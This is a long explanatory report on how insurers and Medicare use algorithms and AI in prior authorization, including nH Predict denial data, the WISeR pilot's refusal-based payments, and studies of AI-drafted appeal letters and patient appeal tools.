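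Even the 17% could overstate wrongful denials, because an insurer may reverse a reasonable denial when better notes arrive or to avoid a ruling by the independent reviewer. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's. An insurer that approved every appeal without reading it would have a reversal rate of 100%, regardless of how many of its original denials were wrong.

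That defence raises doubts about the original decisions, because if an insurer will pay for nearly anyone who objects, its refusals mainly affect people who don't. The 984 unchallenged denials would save insurers up to $16 million at Original Medicare's average price of about $16,000 a stay, before subtracting the cost of whatever care those patients got instead.

Even patients who win their appeals lose time waiting for a decision. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that appeal decisions took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, usually while the patient waited in hospital. LeadingAge represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, including nursing homes, which earn more when insurers approve more stays, but these figures come from the OIG's inspectors.

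### Why the naviHealth figures don't test nH Predict

NaviHealth handled half of the admission requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm.

The figures concern whether a patient may enter a nursing facility, while the dispute over nH Predict is about its role in deciding when a patient already there has to leave. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, more than a year before the month HHS OIG studied. If so, the 14% reflects decisions naviHealth's staff made without nH Predict, using whatever criteria and other software they had.

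The patients in the Lokken suit may yet disprove the company's account. But even if coordinators were still consulting nH Predict in June 2024, comparing 14% with 11% would not show the tool's effect, because naviHealth's clients may have sent it different kinds of patients or given it stricter instructions.

Refusals to extend a stay would be much better evidence about the tool. HHS OIG's report leaves them out, though LeadingAge says facilities typically must make two to four further requests after a patient is admitted. Appeals against ending a stay also go first to an outside review organisation rather than the insurer, so there is no reason to expect the 95% figure to apply to them.

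Some of the largest differences the inspectors found can be explained without AI. Insurers denied 40% of requests for people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some insurers said these residents could return to their nursing homes and get occasional nursing or outpatient therapy there, or were too impaired to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Those are judgements about who should get skilled care, and a reviewer with a paper checklist could apply them as consistently as software. For-profit insurers also denied more requests (13%) than nonprofit ones (8%).

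### Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two costlier kinds of post-acute care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities give intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, who stay more than 25 days on average. According to KFF, Original Medicare pays an average of $24,000 for a stay in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital.

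Insurers refused most of these requests. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 requests of each kind.

| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| Appealed | 216 | 1,674 | 2,340 |
| Reversed on appeal | 205 | 720 | 842 |
| Reversals as a share of denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Never appealed | 984 | 3,726 | 4,160 |

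Insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials for rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term care hospitals, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. But for every 10,000 requests, they reversed about four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities, because they had denied a much larger share of requests and patients appealed more often. The lower overturn rates therefore don't show that insurers made fewer mistakes with the more expensive care.

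A high denial rate for a $43,000 stay does not by itself show error, since some of the refused patients may well have done fine somewhere less intensive. The variation between insurers is harder to defend. MedCity News (2026) reports that CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for all other insurers. For rehabilitation facilities, UnitedHealth denied 66%, Humana 54% and CVS 51%, compared with 41% for the others. The overturn rate for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Medicare's coverage criteria are the same for all insurers, so unless their patients or the doctors' requests differ enormously, some are refusing care that others would approve.

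UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of facility, and Elkins accepted this when she excused the company from producing documents about those facilities. UnitedHealth's denial rates were therefore highest in the two settings where, on the evidence so far, it does not use its best-known algorithm. It might use other software there, but anyone asking why insurers refuse so much post-acute care should look at their policies as well as their algorithms.

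### Two earlier investigations

In 2022 the Inspector General examined a random sample of denials, so the results didn't depend on which denials were appealed. According to the physical therapists' association APTA, the office drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers and had experts review them. They concluded that 13% of the prior authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules.

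In a sample of 250 cases, 13% is about 33 denials, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The result does not contradict the 17% from June 2024. The older sample covered every kind of care, and the experts judged whether a request met the rules, while an insurer can reverse a denial for other reasons.

The reviewers found that some insurers had wrongly refused care because they applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules or asked for documents they did not need. Others had made manual or computer errors. Two of these errors required nothing that most people would call AI. In one, an insurer refused a nursing-facility stay to a patient with infected skin and pressure ulcers who could not walk, arguing that care at home would do. In the other, an insurer's system held the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and treated the therapist as outside its network.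 The insurer noticed this programming error only when the inspectors asked for the data.

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied requests for post-acute care at much higher rates than other requests between 2019 and 2022. In the 2026 discovery order, Elkins cited the finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She used it to explain why older documents were relevant and did not rule on what caused the increase.

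The increase fits the patients' allegations, but UnitedHealth brought in the software at the same time as the contractor's staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes soon afterwards. A stricter policy carried out entirely by people could have produced the same rise.

### How to separate the software from the policy

An experiment could separate them. An insurer would randomly assign its care coordinators to work with or without nH Predict's estimates, while keeping the coverage criteria the same. It would also randomly tell half of each group to meet a length-of-stay target. For the coordinators without nH Predict, the target could be the average stay for each diagnosis. The design gives four combinations:

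| | No target | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **No software** | Ordinary review | Effect of the insurer's policy |
| **Software** | Effect of the forecast | Effect of both together |

If wrongful denials rose wherever staff had a target, with or without the software, the policy would be to blame and removing the software would not help. If they rose only where staff had both, the software would be doing harm by making the target easier to enforce. Wrongful denials might also fall in the group that had the software's forecast but no target, because a coordinator who knows early that a patient will need a ramp or a carer at home can arrange it in time.

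Independent clinicians would then judge the decisions against Medicare's criteria without knowing which group they came from. They would have to review denials that nobody appealed and a sample of approvals, because otherwise software that approved everything would look perfect. The researchers should count wrongful denials per 100 requests rather than per 100 denials, since the software could change the number of denials as well as how often they are wrong. They should also follow patients to see who fell, returned to hospital or did not regain the ability to walk.

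Such a study would have to be large. Suppose insurers deny 12% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, so that about 1.6% of all requests are wrongly denied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.2%, researchers would need about 13,500 requests in each of two groups, and more if they assigned whole teams of coordinators to each group. Experts would have to read some 1,600 denials per group, compared with 250 in the 2022 review. NaviHealth handles half of the nursing-facility requests at 19 large insurers, so it would have enough cases. An insurer might hesitate to tell staff to meet a target that it suspects harms patients, and an ethics board might well refuse to allow it. Comparing reviews done with and without the software would be easier to justify.

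Researchers could also use existing records to estimate nH Predict's effect on admissions. If UnitedHealth is right that coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023, researchers could compare the change in its denial rate after that date with the change at contractors that kept the same practices. The estimate would be rough, because STAT had published its investigation two months earlier and the publicity may have made reviewers more lenient.

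HHS OIG plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files on post-acute requests, according to LeadingAge. OIG has also asked CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot this year to gather more detailed figures and expects to require them from 2027. The contractor's name and the type of service don't show whether a reviewer was shown a prediction, so CMS would need to ask for that as well.

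## What happened when Medicare paid AI companies to review requests?

Until 2026, Original Medicare paid for most treatments without requiring advance approval. On 1 January 2026, it began requiring review of certain treatments in six states, and CMS chose technology companies to review the requests with the help of AI. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is scheduled to run until the end of 2031. CMS pays the companies only for requests they refuse.

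### What the companies review

The most common treatment on the list is the epidural steroid injection, used for back pain. Others include implanted electrical nerve stimulators, keyhole knee surgery for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, counts 13 services, the USC Schaeffer Center counts 14, and Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41. The totals probably differ because some sources count broad groups and others count the procedures within them.

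CMS looked for services that already had published coverage criteria, could harm patients if misused and might have a history of fraud or waste. It left out emergency care, procedures that Medicare covers only for inpatients and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

Each company reviews requests from one state. WEDI (2025), a health information technology group, lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Cohere also sells review software to private insurers.

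Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a 70-year-old man an epidural injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor can ask Innovaccer to approve the injection beforehand. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the man's life, health or recovery. An approval lasts 120 days. If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to one of its clinicians each time.

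The doctor can also give the injection without asking for approval first. The contractor that handles Medicare's claims holds the bill while Innovaccer reviews it. The doctor has 45 days to send the medical records, and Innovaccer has three days to decide after receiving them. The patient gets treated sooner, but the doctor may never get paid. A clinic might take that risk with an injection, but probably not with an expensive implant.

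The same problem makes appeals difficult. A doctor can't formally appeal a refused request. Medicare's usual appeal rights apply only after someone has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied.

Before a company refuses a request, a licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The rule applies only to refusals, so software can approve requests without a clinician. The rule doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch the software's mistakes.

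### How a refusal earns money

Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for what their reviews cost, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits the government for Congress.) The WISeR companies instead get a share of the spending that their refusals avoid. For each refusal that stands, the formula comes to:

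payment = *B* × (1 − *D*) × 0.25 × *Q*

*B* is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid for the treatment in that area, excluding the patient's share. *D* is the discount, the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors in the state were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount keeps companies from earning money on savings that began before they arrived. *Q* depends on the company's scores for accuracy, timeliness and other measures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

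A company earns at most one payment for each patient and treatment, however many times the doctor asks. It earns nothing if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and Medicare can take back money it has already paid.

In an invented example, a treatment has a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5%, and the company reviewing requests for it has a perfect quality score. Each refusal that stands earns the company $237.50. Doctors resubmit 50 of every 100 refused requests within 120 days, and the company approves 40 of those. One of the other 60 refusals is reversed on appeal. The remaining 59 earn a payment, so the average refusal brings in about $140. Each review in this example costs the company $45, which is within PHTI's estimate for private health plans.

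| | Approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment from Medicare | $0 | $140 |
| Cost of reviewing, including resubmissions | $45 | $67.50 |
| Company's expected result | −$45 | about +$73 |

The company is about $118 better off if it refuses. The gap would be somewhat smaller in practice because the company has to pay a clinician to review every refusal.

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that these rules reward companies for getting the first decision right, because they bear the cost of every later review. That is true of refusals that doctors successfully contest, which in the example cost the company $90 each and earn nothing. But a refusal that nobody contests earns $237.50 whether or not it was correct. Even if every resubmission succeeded, refusing would pay better than approving unless doctors resubmitted more than about 84% of refused requests.

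The quality adjustment does little to change this. A company that lost 10% of its payments through poor scores could make up the loss with 11% more refusals that stood. CMS has stronger tools. It audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme. A company that refused almost everything would risk six years of business, so patients' protection depends mainly on how closely CMS checks the decisions.

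The formula also favours refusal in some less obvious ways. The payment rises with the price of the treatment, while the cost of a review probably rises much more slowly. With a $10,000 benchmark, each refusal that stood would earn the company $2,375. The formula doesn't subtract what Medicare spends on whatever the patient gets instead, such as physical therapy or a different operation. And if a discouraged doctor waits more than 120 days to ask again, the company can keep its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the second request.

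However, when WISeR discourages a doctor from making a request, the company earns nothing and Medicare keeps the whole saving. In Medicare's drug plans, most of the effect of prior authorization came from requests that doctors never made.

The companies also have a financial reason to exempt reliable doctors from review. CMS planned for doctors and suppliers to become exempt, starting in July 2026, if they had made at least ten requests and the company had approved at least 90% of them. In the example, the company would lose about $330 reviewing ten requests from a doctor if it approved nine. Innovaccer, however, expects its exemption programme to start only in early 2027.

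### A rushed start

CMS launched WISeR six months after announcing it. EFF sued for the program's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October. EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated government decisions and chose which passages to highlight, but the records come from CMS, its contractors and the companies.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request until the software worked, and told CMS that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because the agency would not delay the start. Under the payment formula, Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals. Approving every request was probably the safest way to handle the unfinished software, since at worst Medicare would pay for some unnecessary treatments, as it had the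 year before.

Ohio's doctors still had trouble. In a March survey, several said they had waited weeks for an answer, and one had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that accompanies each request. Another described watching three patients cry while waiting for a procedure to repair fractured bones in the spine.

Delays also occurred outside Ohio. Status reports from the first months show that companies missed the three-day limit on a significant number of requests and that one request, an extreme case, had gone unanswered for 83 days.

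Medicare's own warnings are more informative, because CMS had every reason to want its programme to succeed. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

- **Genzeon** had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- **Zyter** had sent no decision letters at all, to doctors or patients, when CMS wrote on 27 February.
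- **Virtix** had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
- **Innovaccer** had failed to open its online portal by 5 February, a month after the original deadline. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the other companies, that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews, and that it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

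Most of these failures have little to do with AI. The missing portal and the unsent letter were ordinary software and administrative failures that careful testing would have caught. The letter to Virtix, however, raised doubts about the decisions themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). That requirement doesn't settle whether Virtix's refusals were wrong.

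Some patients had to wait longer. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. Procedures there that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey was small, and the hospitals may be biased because they earn money from these procedures and dislike the paperwork, but the finding fits the company's missed deadlines. In Oklahoma, Tahir interviewed Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who for several years had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived this February, he learned that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

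### How many requests the companies refused

Published counts of refusals differ widely. EFF, citing a status report of 30 March, says that two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 denials, a figure that also leaves out some of the six companies. The article follows a retired carpenter in Washington, where Virtix does the reviewing, so its figure may cover only that state or a shorter period, in which case both counts can be right.

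A third figure comes from Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation Innovaccer gave to doctors in August. The company had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22%, for instance because the treatment was outside the programme, and was waiting for records on another 15%. It was approving about 80%, which must mean 80% of the cases it had decided. On that reading, Innovaccer had refused roughly 5,700 requests in a little over three months.

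None of these figures shows how many patients never got the treatment. That number matters most to patients, and CMS hasn't published it. If a doctor forgets a page and succeeds on the second try, the total may still include one refusal. If a doctor tries three times without success, a single patient may account for three. A company can also refuse a request because of a technical error.

The refusal rates are more useful than the totals. Innovaccer refused about 20% of requests, close to the 22.9% in Original Medicare's older, smaller review programmes. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in its first three months. That doesn't prove it was wrong, because Medicare also refused most ambulance requests at first, with no sign of harm. But Virtix's reviewers had the harder job of judging whether an injection or implant would help someone in pain. Virtix and Innovaccer review much the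 same services, so either Virtix is probably refusing too much or Innovaccer too little, unless doctors send them very different requests or early paperwork mistakes explain most of the gap.

### What happened to treatment

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the first six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the main results.

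| Fall in use, compared with trends elsewhere | January–March | April–June | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 21% | 9% | 15% |
| Other services in the programme | 21% | 18% | about 20% |

The researchers also examined services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. Use of those services did not change significantly, which suggests that WISeR caused the fall in the others. But Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that, before adjustment, use of the services CMS left out fell by 2% in the six states and rose by 5% elsewhere. Some of the measured effect could therefore reflect other differences between the states, though probably not most of it.

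In the same figures, injection use fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so much of the difference was growth that didn't happen in the WISeR states. That may be what CMS wanted, if the growth elsewhere was wasteful.

The study measured how many treatments patients received, so it can't distinguish refusals from delays or from requests that doctors never made. The early backlogs probably explain part of the large drop in the first quarter, since postponing an injection from March to April lowers the first quarter's count and raises the second's. Doctors also learned what the companies wanted to see. Barnett warned that if doctors adapt and most patients get the same care, the programme may add a lot of work for little change. The smaller effect on injections in the second quarter fits that worry, but the effect on the other services barely faded.

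The study also doesn't show whether the patients who missed treatment needed it. Someone with a pinched nerve who goes without an injection may recover anyway, take more painkillers or end up having surgery. To find out, researchers would have to follow those patients for months and record their pain, ability to walk, drug use and later operations. The letters, complaints and status reports don't contain that information either.

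### The case for the programme

Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so some patients get injections and implants that are unlikely to help them. Those patients pay part of the bill and face risks such as infection. CMS also points out that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules. A company that applies those rules correctly refuses only treatment that Medicare was never supposed to pay for.

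Before WISeR, Medicare seldom checked claims. In 2016, GAO reported that less than 1% went through manual review. Health economists at the USC Schaeffer Center, who have studied AI in prior authorization, believe WISeR could save Medicare money. Prior authorization for dialysis ambulance rides has already saved it money.

The savings may be smaller than the government hopes. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year because few patients use these services. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the listed services, and that spending has grown mainly because the average price has risen. Refusing some requests doesn't lower the price of the rest. CMS has separately standardised what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which addresses the price more directly and doesn't require reviewing patients'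 files.

Medicare has good reason to check whether these treatments meet its rules, but that doesn't justify paying reviewers only when they refuse a request. CMS could instead pay the companies a fixed fee per review, with a bonus for decisions that independent clinicians judged correct, including approvals. The programme would no longer pay for itself, and reviewers might work carelessly or approve too much. But an auditor could catch both problems, and a wrongful refusal would no longer earn a reviewer more than a correct approval.

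### How much the AI decides

Descriptions of the AI's role conflict. The USC Schaeffer Center describes software that flags requests as unnecessary or harmful "and denies them". CMS says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. Innovaccer told Ohio's doctors that people can misinterpret its use of AI, and admitted that it could better explain what it does and doesn't do with AI. It uses several AI tools, including one that turns scanned pages into text, and has tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts.

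Innovaccer says its AI mostly helps people find things in files. That is plausible, especially since so many of the early problems involved letters, portals and tracking numbers. But the company is describing its own product, and the other five companies' products may work differently. Even a search tool can lead to a wrongful refusal if it misses a passage.

EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias or tendency to invent information. EFF's list of the records released so far includes contracts, applications, payment rules and status reports, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing documents, so tests may yet appear. For now, outsiders can't tell how often the software makes mistakes or how often clinicians overrule it.

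The *JAMA* study doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization, because it compares states that had prior authorization with states that didn't. Having nurses review faxed requests might have reduced treatment just as much. The companies would also have the same incentive to refuse if they used no AI, because Medicare pays for a refusal whether a person or an AI suggested it.

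### The fight in Congress

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. Federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to cancel them. The health department argued that its WISeR notice was only guidance, but on 12 May 2026 GAO found that it was a rule because it created new requirements for doctors and could affect which claims Medicare paid. Hanson reports that GAO also thought the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

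GAO's decision did not stop the programme, but Senator Ron Wyden, one of the four, introduced a resolution to repeal it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending WISeR.

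If WISeR survives, CMS may add more companies, regions and services. Possible additions in an internal plan from June 2025 include cancer treatment, MRI scans, air ambulances and drugs without published coverage criteria. Several of these would go beyond the limits that make the current programme easier to defend. A patient can usually wait a few weeks for a steroid injection, often in pain, but the same delay could allow a cancer to spread. Without published criteria, neither the patient nor an auditor could easily show that a refusal was wrong.

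## Can doctors and patients use AI to win approval?

Doctors, hospitals and patients are also adopting AI to get requests approved and denials reversed. For the woman with the broken hip, the hospital's software could compare the request with her plan's criteria, search her chart for the therapist's note the plan will want, and draft the letter. If the plan refused, software could estimate an appeal's chance of success and write the appeal.

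### Letters that score well

Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, tested three models on 45 invented cases that a physician had judged realistic. The cases ranged from arthritis drugs to cell therapy for cancer. Each model wrote one letter per case, and the researchers scored each of the 135 letters out of 12. They gave marks for accurate facts, a good medical argument, a full record of earlier treatments and an answer to the insurer's likely objection, among other things. The average score was 11.69 for GPT-4o, 11.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

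The models were not given the insurer's criteria and had to guess the objection. In 16 cases the insurer wanted proof that the patient had already tried other treatments. Claude fully addressed that demand in 15 of them, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in only eight.

A second check looked for administrative details that the score did not cover.

| Letters, out of 45, that included | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
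|---|---|---|---|
| A billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| How long the approval should last | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Where the treatment would take place | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| A plan for follow-up | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Many payers' systems need the billing code to process a request, so leaving it out can delay a strong case. But this should be easy to fix, because the clinic's records contain the codes and ordinary software can copy them into the form. The prompt also didn't include an instruction to add these details, and newer models given a checklist would presumably do better.

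Wrong details are harder to catch than missing ones. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters for kidney patients. Awan and Raza's prompt supplied the diagnosis codes, but here the model had to choose them. It got them right in 23 letters (79%). Most of its mistakes concerned the stage of the patient's kidney disease. One letter cited a trial of an anaemia drug to support the use of a phosphate-lowering drug.

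Neither study sent a letter to an insurer. A rubric score shows whether a letter contains what the researchers think a good letter needs. Approval also depends on the patient's coverage, the records behind the letter and the person or software reviewing it. If a plan excludes a drug, even a perfect letter will probably fail. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined independent reviews of refusals to cover GLP-1 drugs from 2020 to 2025 and found that patients seldom won. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals were for uses the FDA had not approved.

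A strong medical argument may also fail to address the reason for a denial. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers selling plans to individuals on the government's insurance marketplaces attributed only 5% of in-network denials to a lack of medical necessity, 25% to administrative reasons and 36% to "other" reasons. Most of these denials were for bills, and the mix may differ for advance requests. But the models were weakest at the administrative details, which may matter more often than the medical argument.

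### A measured fall in denials

The best evidence that software can prevent denials comes from a tool that doesn't use AI. Chen, Carpenter and colleagues studied it in radiotherapy at Northwell, a large New York health system, in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (2025). When a doctor ordered treatment, the software used fixed rules to identify the payer, collect the necessary records, compare the order with the payer's criteria and flag anything missing.

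Insurers issued denials in 7.6% of 4,148 cases before the software was introduced and in 2.6% of 2,403 cases with it. The median wait for approval fell from 4.2 working days to 2.8. Doctors' choice of treatments did not change significantly, so the software probably didn't succeed by steering them towards the treatments insurers approve most readily.

The comparison was mostly with earlier cases, so changes in insurers' behaviour could explain part of the fall. The research team included employees of the software's maker. The team also counted a denial whenever the record showed that staff had to contact the payer again, so some "denials" may have been requests for information. Even so, a fall of two-thirds is large and suggests that knowing what the payer wants helps more than writing persuasively.

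Evidence on time saved is thinner. Awan and Raza estimate that a doctor could review an AI draft in five to ten minutes instead of spending 20 to 30 writing a letter, but they didn't time anyone. In Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun*, the co-owner of a physiotherapy chain says a tool called Spry cut hours of work on requests and appeals to minutes, but this is only one customer's account. Chen and colleagues measured how long patients waited for approval but didn't measure staff time.

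### Choosing which denials to appeal

Predicting the result of an appeal is harder than writing one. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* includes a prediction test built from past cases in New York and California. A model reads a short description of a denial and predicts whether an independent reviewer would reverse it. Published case summaries often reveal the result, so Mike Gartner, who created the test, tried to keep only what a patient would have known before appealing.

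The model can also flag a case as having too little information to predict the outcome. "My hospital stay was denied" is almost useless for a prediction because insurers refuse hospital stays for good and bad reasons. Naming a drug can help much more. In California's state-regulated commercial plans, reviewers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni for hepatitis C. Gartner compares such a prediction to a weather forecast, which is good enough to justify carrying an umbrella but not betting one's wellbeing. A pessimistic prediction could discourage someone from making a valid appeal. But most people never appeal, so a tool that told them when they had a strong case could do much more good than harm.

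Hospitals would prefer to predict denials before they send the bill. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that estimate a claim's risk of denial, look up the payer's policy and suggest changes. In testing, the prediction model caught 76% of denials, and 80% of the claims it flagged were denied. Because the researchers used synthetic claims and fictional policies, these figures are a poor guide to how the model would perform with a real insurer.

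### Tools for patients

Some organizations offer these tools directly to patients, either free or for a fee. Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit, is free to patients and receives grants, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). Its AI reads the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal. Sheer Health explains bills for free and charges to handle disputes, InsuranceNewsNet reports. Claimable charges patients about $50 per appeal, according to TIME (2026). It covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

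Claimable and Counterforce report their own success rates, and none of the figures comes with an independent audit. Claimable's rate is 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, 80% in TIME and 87% in Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims*. Counterforce's rate is just over 50% in GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) and 70% in ABC11's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials*. Differences in the dates and the mix of cases may explain some of the variation.

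Even an accurate success rate would mean little unless we knew how often similar patients win without the tool. Medicare Advantage plans reverse about 81% of the denials that patients and doctors appeal. Pennsylvania's state review programme reversed 50% in its first year, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania program helps overturn 50% of health insurance denials in first year*. Marketplace insurers reverse about a third. A success rate of 75% would be well above average against a marketplace insurer but slightly below average against a Medicare Advantage plan. Claimable also chooses which treatments it handles appeals for, and it may have started with those that are easiest to win. A fair test would randomly assign patients with similar denials to use the tool or appeal in the usual way, then count how many in each group got the treatment.

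In April, Claimable (2026), which already served patients, launched a version of its tool for drugmakers, health systems and specialty pharmacies. A drugmaker earns money when a patient wins an appeal for its drug. The patient usually benefits too, but a drugmaker has little reason to pay for a tool that shows when a cheaper drug would work as well and need no appeal.

### When both sides automate

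Suppose a hospital group and an insurer are each deciding whether to buy AI for requests and reviews. The figures here are invented and show yearly changes from today. The software costs each buyer $2 million. If only one side automates, it gains $5 million at the other's expense, the hospitals by getting more care approved or the insurer by refusing more. If both automate, those gains cancel out, and each side spends another $1 million handling the extra messages and appeals.

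| | Insurer doesn't automate | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals don't automate** | Hospitals 0, insurer 0 | Hospitals −5, insurer +3 |
| **Hospitals automate** | Hospitals +3, insurer −5 | Hospitals −3, insurer −3 |

The hospitals do better by automating whether or not the insurer does. If the insurer doesn't automate, they gain $3 million instead of nothing, and if it does, they lose $3 million instead of $5 million. The insurer faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both buy the software and together end up $6 million worse off than if neither had.

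The table leaves out savings in staff time. If automation saved each side more than $3 million in labour, both would be better off than today. The table also leaves out patients, who gain when the hospitals' extra $5 million pays for care they need but may lose when it pays for unnecessary care.

PHTI's report of "bot wars" broadly supports this picture. One healthcare provider, whose review queue kept growing, said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions." PHTI concluded that AI may make requests cheaper for individual organisations but has not reduced costs for the system as a whole. Its evidence is mostly comments from a private workshop in January 2026, and the report does not compare the number of requests before and after automation. Insurers have also reduced the number of requests. They dropped 11% of their prior authorization requirements in 2025, according to AJMC (2026).

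Insurers complain that providers use AI to file too many appeals. Fawad Butt, a former chief data officer of UnitedHealthcare, told Healthcare Brew that insurers face a "deluge of appeals" from providers whose software "essentially keeps appealing everything". Butt's own company sells AI agents to both insurers and providers. The counterargument is that appeals have been too rare, since fewer than 1% of denied marketplace claims were appealed in 2024. The share of appeals that succeed would help to settle the dispute. If it held steady as appeals increased, the additional appeals would be about as strong as the old ones. If it fell sharply, the software would probably be filing weak cases.

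### When automation could help both sides

Automation is most likely to help both sides when it removes a round of review instead of speeding it up. This requires the doctor's software and the insurer's to use the same criteria, and the insurer to immediately approve any request that clearly meets them. In one of PHTI's examples, a doctor requests an MRI for back pain, the record shows the patient meets the criteria, and approval arrives during the appointment. If a document is missing, the doctor learns this while the patient is still in the room.

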